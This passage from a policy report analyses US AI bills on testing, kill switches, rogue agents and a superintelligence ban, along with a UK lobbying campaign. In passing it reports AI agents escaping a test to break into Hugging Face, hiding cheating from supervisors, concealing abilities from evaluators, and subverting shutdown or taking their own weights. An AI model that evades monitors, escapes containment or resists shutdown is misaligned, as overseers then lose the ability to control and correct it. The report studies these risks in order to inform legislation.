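It is unclear whether Larkspur has any duties at that point. The U.S. Senate text treats anyone who takes steps to begin a training run as a developer, which suggests that it does. But a system is covered only once its training has used more than 10^26 operations, and Larkspur's run does not pass that threshold until about day 79.

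After training, Larkspur's engineers use the model for several months to write code. This does not count as deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody. The Secretary could still demand the weights, because the duty to hand over materials does not depend on a release, but Larkspur has no obligation to tell the Secretary that the model exists. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an otherwise enthusiastic analysis by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The July 2026 breach has made that criticism more persuasive, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI model.

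Larkspur then prepares to sell access. It joins the programme and hands over everything the department requests. Suppose the red team finds that the model hides some of its abilities from evaluators. The department sends Larkspur a formal report on the risks and may recommend ways to contain them. Larkspur can disagree with all of it and release the model the next day, because the only condition for release is taking part and supplying what the Secretary asked for.

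Suppose Larkspur withholds its training data for fear of copyright suits. The bill would bar it from releasing the model, and 90 days of fines would cost it at least $90 million. Releasing the model anyway carries the same minimum fine. The bill sets no maximum and provides no hearing or appeal, so Larkspur would have to contest the fine in court.

If Larkspur publishes the weights for anyone to download, that also counts as deployment. A second company that substantially modifies the model for commercial use then becomes a developer with the same duties, even if the modification took very little computation.

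The weak point in this sequence is the word "participate", which the bill does not define. If it means completing the tests, a slow department could delay a release indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for them. If it means joining the programme and answering requests, Larkspur could release the model before anyone had tested it.

### A shutdown order after an incident

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The draft text is dated 13 July, so they had started work before the disclosure.

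The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Systems available only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

When a threshold is set in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it rises as computing gets cheaper. Larkspur's model needs about 68 million chip-hours on H100s. If an hour costs $2, that is $136 million and the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $1, the same model costs $68 million and the bill no longer covers it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct for this in the yearly update of definitions that the bill requires. Unlike the Energy Secretary under S. 2938, the Secretary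 would not have to wait for Congress to approve the update.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. There are four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
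- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that such an incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Because it requires an incident, this power is narrower than the one described in the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), which covers any system that can cause catastrophic harm. The response would also have to be proportionate, so the Secretary might only order a company to suspend some accounts.

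A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users where it could. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The fine in S. 2938, by contrast, is a minimum.

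The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which Lieu (2026) cited in *AI is already too powerful* to argue for a kill switch. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside red-teaming "or other structured testing" and involve a system the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

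The government could answer the first point by arguing that the test was over by the time the agents reached Hugging Face, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. The second point is harder to predict because the agent combined the unreleased model with one of OpenAI's GPT models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors could remove the doubt by limiting the exemption to tests that stay contained.

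A shutdown order would also do little about weights that people have already downloaded, since the developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines. Lieu's argument for passing the bill quickly, in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), was about closed-weight models, which run on computers the developer controls or rents.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Chris Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat, signed on as a cosponsor in October, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu wants the bill passed before the new Congress begins in January, when he becomes caucus chair, the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats.

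### Standards for finding rogue agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, is mainly meant to protect organizations that have AI agents operating in their networks. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, a year to write standards for these agents. An organization that followed the standards would keep a continuous inventory of its agents, verify who built each one, monitor what they do and be able to withdraw their access at any time. It would also keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed.

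These standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but contractors bidding for new federal work would have to meet them, according to Sabin's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Federal agencies would also have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). A contractor could lose business by ignoring the standards, but a developer whose agent escaped would not face a fine under this bill. By the definition used here, the bill is therefore a binding limit only for federal contractors and agencies.

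Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which work in network security and internet infrastructure, support the bill and could sell more of their services if it passed. Infoblox praised it for building on the domain name system, a large part of the company's business. The three companies' support helps the sponsors, but it is weak evidence of how AI developers would react to a compulsory version.

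Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill relies on audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing their own new requirements for audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. In November Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in place, but there was no matching bill text by the end of the month.

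| Proposal | Covered models | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty | Sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework, 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Hold a licence | New independent body | No figure; refusal of a licence | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Outline only |
| Extreme-risk framework, 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or for certain dangerous fields | Notify before training; get a licence before release | Undecided | No figure; refusal of a licence | Romney (R), Reed (D), Jerry Moran (R), King (independent) | Led to a bill that lapsed |
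| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | Take part in testing; hand over materials on request | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day; no release | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | In Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Over $100 million in computing; at least $500 million in yearly revenue | Be able to shut down; report incidents; obey orders | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | In House Homeland Security Committee |
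| Stop Rogue AI Act, 2026 | AI agents, with no size threshold | Follow NIST standards; voluntary for most | Federal agencies, through purchasing | Loss of federal contracts | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Introduced in September 2026 |

LegisLetter's tracker page for S. 2938 lists only one cosponsor besides the bill's two authors, a Republican from Tennessee. It shows no action since the bill went to committee the day it was introduced.

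However, Democrats plan many AI bills for January 2027, when they take control of Congress, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that some would require independent testing of advanced systems. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

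### Would compulsory testing give the government a veto?

In Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former White House adviser on AI, described S. 2938 as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) gave the same impression, reporting that a model would have to meet the bill's safety criteria before release, but the bill's text contains no such criteria.

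Ball's objection still has merit. Officials would decide what to request from a developer and when it had supplied enough, and the developer could not release the model until they were satisfied. They would have no deadline, so a Secretary who disliked a company could keep asking for more. Because the department would have to recommend licensing requirements within a year, companies also have reason to see the tests as a first step towards a real veto. Chemical Facility Security News expects the scheme to turn into active regulation.

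Events in June 2026 gave critics an example. President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models. The Commerce Department then put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls.

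*What Should Be Done* (Ball, Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had become compulsory approval in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that wants more federal oversight, also called it a de facto licensing regime. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned that an AI approval agency would probably punish companies that were out of political favour, and that the temptation to do so is greater because people use AI to express themselves.

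The episode also weakens the case against legislation, because Anthropic lost access to its market without any statute on model approval. *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) had discussed in May why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority for compulsory vetting. A statute would supply that authority, but it could also specify what officials may demand, how long they may take and who hears an appeal. The Kill Switch Act does some of this by listing incidents and providing a route to court. S. 2938 does much less, and adding a deadline and an appeal would answer much of Ball's objection without weakening the tests.

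Other critics worry more that regulation would slow American developers. Reason argued that developers would put time and money into precautions instead of keeping America's lead, though it gave no estimate of the delay. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) favours the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre, which works with companies by agreement. This would cost developers less, but a company with something to hide could refuse to take part.

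A licensing law would also face challenges in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines possible suits under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. It describes the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants as tested models for AI licensing, and therefore presents the legal risks as a reason for careful drafting.

Ball supports some regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies rather than regulating particular models. The revenue test in the Kill Switch Act partly follows this approach. S. 2938 has no such test, so a small laboratory that crossed the compute threshold would have the same duties as Google.

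The sponsors of S. 2938 present it as a way to gather information. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley said that testing would leave Congress and the public better informed about potential risks. Blumenthal said that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. The sponsors' argument is a good answer to the objection that the bill sets a safety standard models must pass, but it doesn't address concerns about delay or political misuse. Moran, defending the Kill Switch Act, said that AI should keep advancing and that people should keep the ability to control what they build. That bill is easier to defend against the charge that it creates a veto over new models, because developers can release whatever they like until something goes wrong.

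### Who would hold the weights?

S. 2938 also raises a security concern because the Energy Department could demand a copy of a model's weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. At two bytes per parameter, Larkspur's trillion-parameter model would take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If the department collected the weights of every leading American model, a foreign intelligence service could steal them all in a single break-in.

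With a model's weights, testers can retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards, and look inside it for signs that it is concealing an ability. Both are difficult if the company only lets them send the model questions. The Energy Department also has long experience guarding secrets because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

But the bill does not specify how the department should store the weights, who may see them or what happens after a leak. The 2024 framework would at least have set security standards for developers, and the Kill Switch Act would have a company preserve its weights after an order without handing them over. Hawley and Blumenthal did not mention the security of the weights in their statements introducing S. 2938. The bill would let the Secretary accept tests on a developer's own computers, because weights are only among the things the department "may" request.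 That would avoid creating a second copy of the weights, but the developer could then watch the tests and learn what the government was looking for.

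## What would the US moratorium and superintelligence ban bills do?

Two bills by Sanders would stop activities that the testing and shutdown bills allow. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) would freeze data centre construction, which would slow the growth of computing power but leave every existing model and data centre in use. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it. It would also outlaw any system with at least one of several warning traits, and today's leading models almost certainly qualify.

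### What the data centre bill would freeze

Sanders introduced S. 4214 on 25 March 2026 and unveiled the policy with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The bill still had no Senate cosponsors in late April, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June with nine other Democrats.

The sponsors wanted to give Congress time to write strong federal rules, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. They were concerned about jobs as well as safety. The bill's findings open by citing ten prominent people, six of them for predictions or plans about replacing workers. Only the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives odds of human extinction, at 10 to 20 percent.

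The U.S. Senate text defines an AI data centre as a site that developers use to build or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or enough wiring to deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Adjoining sites with the same owner count as one, so a company could not avoid the definition by splitting up a campus. The power test would also cover some large scientific supercomputers unrelated to chatbots.

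The conditions for lifting the halt cover much more than safety. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, checking that they do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity. Other laws would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and ensure that the public shares in AI companies' wealth. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could reject them.

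These conditions would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium in one sentence without meeting any of them. They are better understood as the sponsors' opening terms for a negotiation. The halt would give the industry a strong reason to negotiate, because without it the industry could accept having no legislation at all.

The bill includes an export rule to keep companies from building abroad instead. From the day of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems for AI data centres in any country that lacks laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium at home. The rule also covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and makes no exception for allies. Few countries, if any, would qualify to receive these exports at first. American chipmakers would lose most of their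 AI market at home and abroad, while Chinese chipmakers could go on supplying Chinese data centres.

### How stopping buildings limits computation

Training a frontier model takes many chips at one site or at closely linked sites, with enough electricity and cooling to run them for months. Thirty thousand Nvidia H100s can train a trillion-parameter model in about three months. If each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, they need roughly 42 megawatts, about twice the bill's power limit. Under the moratorium, a developer could not build a new site for such a training run or expand an existing one.

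But the developer could still train the model on chips it already had. S. 4214 would limit how fast companies add computing power, but not how much of it they use to train one model. In a year, the same 30,000 chips could perform about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, nearly four times as many as in the three-month run. A cap on training compute could forbid the year-long run. S. 4214 would allow it, though the company would have to wait longer for the model.

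The halt on upgrades matters nearly as much as the halt on construction. If new chips did twice the work for the same electricity, a company could double its computing power by replacing the chips in its existing data centres. The bill does not define upgrading, but its definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so installing faster chips would very likely count. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one probably would not.

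Developers could still improve their models by moving chips from serving customers to research and by using better algorithms. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a frozen stock of chips would achieve as much as one that doubled every year without such improvements. The freeze would therefore take some time to slow the leading companies, and it would not limit the abilities of models already in use.

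The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to publish each data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and cooling chemicals every quarter. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the models that a company trains on them, both of which an official would need to know to enforce a limit on frontier AI.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced their ban bill on 3 September 2026 with a short summary and released the text on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) named no other sponsors. Ro Khanna of California, who had become the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, issued a statement the same day with a much smaller request, for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

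The definition of superintelligence narrowed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary had included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only equals people at most office work would count as superintelligence under the summary but not under the text.

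A system also counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it does poorly at ordinary tasks. The summary covered only disempowerment, with overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example.

The bill also bans precursors to superintelligence, because officials could not safely test whether a machine can overpower humanity and would have to judge from lesser abilities. It defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to bypass restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,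 to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors' announcement in early September also named subverting shutdown commands as an ability to ban.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits. The ban on deployment covers a company's internal use, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not restrict. "Possess" could apply to someone who has downloaded a model's weights, and "fund" to an investor.

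### The pause, the department and the penalties

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, which is the European Union's threshold and a tenth of the one in S. 2938. A training run on 30,000 H100s would reach it on the eighth day. The small model in the EU's official example used less than 1 percent of that amount, so the pause would not apply to models like it.

Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would depend largely on politics. A president who wanted development to resume would have a reason to fill the posts quickly, but senators who opposed resuming it could delay nominees, and Congress could refuse to fund the department. By contrast, ending the data centre moratorium would take an act of Congress.

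After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before developing a system and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public. In 2024, Romney and three other senators proposed a similar requirement to give notice before training, but their framework did not require companies to hold a charter. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

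A company that broke or evaded the rules would face dissolution. Most American companies get their charters from a state, so a federal charter would also give the department one it could revoke itself. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, so an engineer who read a warning about a model's traits and ignored it could face prosecution.

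### Would a frontier model of late 2026 be illegal?

Anthropic's models make a good test case because METR has studied how much they speed up the company's own research. Whether they are superintelligent depends first on which humans the law compares them with. A current frontier model probably does better than an average adult at most written tasks that anyone would think to list, and a prosecutor could argue that this is enough. The argument is weaker if the comparison is with specialists in each field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, reports that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

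The definition, as Stan gives it, doesn't specify whether the comparison is with average people or experts. The sponsors describe superintelligence as something companies have yet to build, so they presumably mean experts. On that reading, the definition doesn't cover Anthropic's models, though it may soon. Those models also wouldn't meet the criterion about disempowering humanity. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was alarming, but even that fell far short of overpowering a state.

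The problems begin with the precursors, the most important of which concerns AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organization GovAI, AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Reason argues that the word "automate" is enough to make this precursor cover current models. AISI's usage supports that reading, since AISI calls the growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation" even while people remain in charge. A defence lawyer would answer that automating a process means automating all of it.

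That would leave the phrase "greatly accelerate". METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the speed-up, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI added over 50 percent to the original pace. The figure would be over 15 percent at the bottom of METR's range and over 100 percent at the top.

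A court could reasonably decide that 15 percent is not "greatly", but Anthropic has made that harder to argue. Its safety policy has a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It could still argue that the models in use today do not meet the "greatly" standard, but the filing makes that defence awkward.

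The other traits vary in how easily they would catch the same models:

- **Hacking into computers.** Anthropic's models entered other organizations' systems during tests. A misconfigured test affects who deserves the blame, but the models plainly had the ability.
- **Helping to design weapons.** The answer depends on whom the model helps, because a chemist needs less help than a beginner. Since the trait is a capacity, a model that refuses such requests could still have it.
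- **Deceiving humans.** Any competent language model can write a convincing lie. OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors, as Axios reported.
- **Modifying its own functions.** Some agents can rewrite their own instructions, notes and tools, but they don't normally have access to their weights. The bill would need to specify which of these counts.
- **Subverting shutdown commands.** A finding would depend on the test, and on whether one failure in an artificial setting is enough to "display" the trait.

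A single trait is enough, so these models would almost certainly be illegal even though they are probably not superintelligent. Reason is right about the effect of the text. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, in which they described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI".

The sponsors' closest reply came from Casar at the bill's unveiling, two months before Reason's article. He said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring. He is right about the pause, because many specialized medical models fall below 10^25 operations. But his remarks don't address the objection about precursors, and neither Reason nor Roll Call describes the precursors as limited to large models.

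A better defence is that the sponsors meant to cover current models. In the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar complained that models had become too powerful to control properly and wanted Congress to ban such systems immediately. If the agents that escaped in July are the problem, a law that exempted them would not address it.

That defence fits poorly with the rest of the bill, because chartering companies to sell advanced AI makes little sense if every advanced model is illegal. The sponsors presumably expect developers to remove the forbidden traits under the department's supervision. Developers might be able to keep a model from learning about weapons by leaving that information out of the training data. Deception is much harder to remove, because a model that can write a novel or play a negotiator can also mislead people. The bill could avoid most of the problem by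 setting a level of severity for each trait and giving developers time to make existing models comply.

### Who supported the ban, and who thought it went too far

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on the result. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their support shows that some people inside the companies have this fear, but a few signatures can't show how common it is.

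Sanders based his argument on statements by the companies' leaders. He told reporters that if they acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. This argument puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does. Its weakness is that the bill has to specify which models are too dangerous to build, and a general admission of danger does not identify them.

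Some people who share Sanders's fears would not endorse his bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

Gary Marcus opposed a permanent ban by one country acting alone (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, and still wanted the AI agency he had asked the Senate for in 2023.

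Marcus's point about permanence has some merit. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Sanders quoted in his data centre bill, called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The ban bill includes neither condition. Congress could repeal the ban, but scientists who solved the safety problem would have to persuade a majority of politicians before anyone could use their solution. Adding both conditions would bring the bill closer to what the Statement's signatories endorsed.

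The bill's domestic ban and pause would apply whether or not other countries agreed. The new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, and the United States would use export controls to keep others from building it. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere objected to the United States acting alone. The findings of the data centre bill quote earlier statements by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic supporting a slowdown if other countries joined in.

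Congress can order departments to seek a treaty, but the president decides how hard to pursue one. The day before the unveiling, Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Sanders was also addressing politicians who might succeed Trump when he said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

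### A narrower ban on AI that builds AI

On 6 November, the day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. In a podcast interview released five days later, he proposed a "skinny bill" to stop RSI until people have better control of the situation. Because the halt would last only until then, his proposal is closer to a moratorium than to the permanent ban he had introduced in September. He called the bill a priority for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it.

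In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

Asked how a ban on self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. But that bill uses the term only once and never defines it, according to Reason, so a skinny bill would have to start with a definition. AISI notes that people often use the term to mean fully automating AI research, with no human intervention. A ban on that would not affect today's models, because people still direct the work. It would also take effect only after the process it was meant to prevent had begun. The September bill's wording on precursors would apply much earlier and stop a good deal of current research.

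A law could fall between the two by requiring a person to approve each major training run, or by capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI research, as Kokotajlo proposed to the Senate in September. A required approval is easy to check, but it would mean little if the person giving it no longer understood the research. A cap would slow the research, but checking it would probably take the kind of deep access that METR needed for its estimate about Anthropic, and the public version of METR's report contains redactions.

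It is uncertain how much time legislators have to settle this. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. AISI thinks progress could slow down or speed up. If Mowshowitz's extrapolation is close to right, a bill introduced in January 2027 would have only months to pass before AI met the strictest definition of self-improvement.

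## How did more than 100 UK parliamentarians come to back binding rules?

In late 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began individually contacting members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Its staff met those who agreed, briefed them on the risk of human extinction, and invited them to sign a four-sentence statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed. The signatories called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much less restrictive than the ban ControlAI wants.

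### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work there, dates the first briefings to September 2024 and a systematic effort to November, while the organisation's impact report counts from December. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that ControlAI had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that it had held 140 first briefings by February 2026, all but 14 of them with parliamentarians themselves, not just their staff.

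Two people from ControlAI usually attended. Many listeners were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. One parliamentarian interrupted halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since tried to mention practical steps earlier. Signing the statement is the usual first step. Some supporters go on to speak publicly, and ControlAI offers them help with debates, amendments and draft laws. Its staff advised on Sobel's kill-switch amendment, for example.

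MPs and staffers who saw the statement early warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. The total then rose steadily to 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing colleagues and recruitment sped up.

*ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), a summary by the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, reports that 48.5 percent of briefings with politicians who did not already support the campaign led to a signature. That is a high rate for unsolicited approaches, although people who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. Briefings can't explain all the signatures. Even if all of the 160 or so meetings had been with people who had yet to sign, they would have produced about 78 supporters at that rate, so more than 40 must have signed by email or in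 some other way.

### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Signatories are therefore reporting this view without saying themselves that AI might kill everyone. They then praise specialised AI for its benefits to growth and public services, but state without hedging that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The statement ends by urging the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

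Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto. A Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep it, and an opposition member can sign to point out that the government hasn't. This makes the statement fairly easy to support. It contains no date, compute threshold or penalty, and a signatory could have in mind anything from a duty to publish safety plans to a licensing requirement.

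On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI calls for a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez writes that conversations with parliamentarians moved towards a ban as they came to understand the issue. ControlAI also had a bill drafted, presented it to the prime minister's office and invited MPs to introduce it. This programme goes further than the statement the parliamentarians backed. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign, then listed its proposals. These included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, but the parliamentarians he mentioned had not signed up to the list. Some were willing to go further, and in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's ban bill, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence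 ban, No 10 says no*.

### Who signed

The number of supporters passed 100 in the second week of December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. There were 125 in May 2026, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's website named 120 of them.

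| Legislature | Members (approximate for the Lords) | Named supporters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 650 | 44 | 7% |
| House of Lords | 800 | 44 | 5–6% |
| Scottish Parliament | 129 | 16 | 12% |
| Welsh Senedd | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 90 | 7 | 8% |

The campaign did best in the three legislatures whose members cannot vote on a Westminster bill.

ControlAI does not list its supporters' parties, but they are public record. Of the 44 MPs, 25 won their seats for Labour in 2024, five for the Scottish National Party, four each for Plaid Cymru and the Greens, three for the Conservatives, and one each for the Liberal Democrats, Alliance and the SDLP. Every Plaid Cymru and Green MP elected that year is on the list. The Labour signatories are about 6 percent of the 411 MPs elected for the party, and the government could lose all 25 votes and still pass its bills.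 The Conservative share is under 3 percent. In the Lords, Conservatives are the largest group, with about 17 of the 44 names, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Peers have no seats to defend and less reason to worry about party managers, which may explain part of the difference.

Some supporters have probably left office since signing. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, two days after ControlAI counted 125 supporters. An Act passed in March also ended hereditary peers' right to sit in the Lords, though some have returned as life peers, according to the House of Lords Library. The hereditary signatories included Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened the first Lords debate on the subject.

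### Was the campaign unusually effective?

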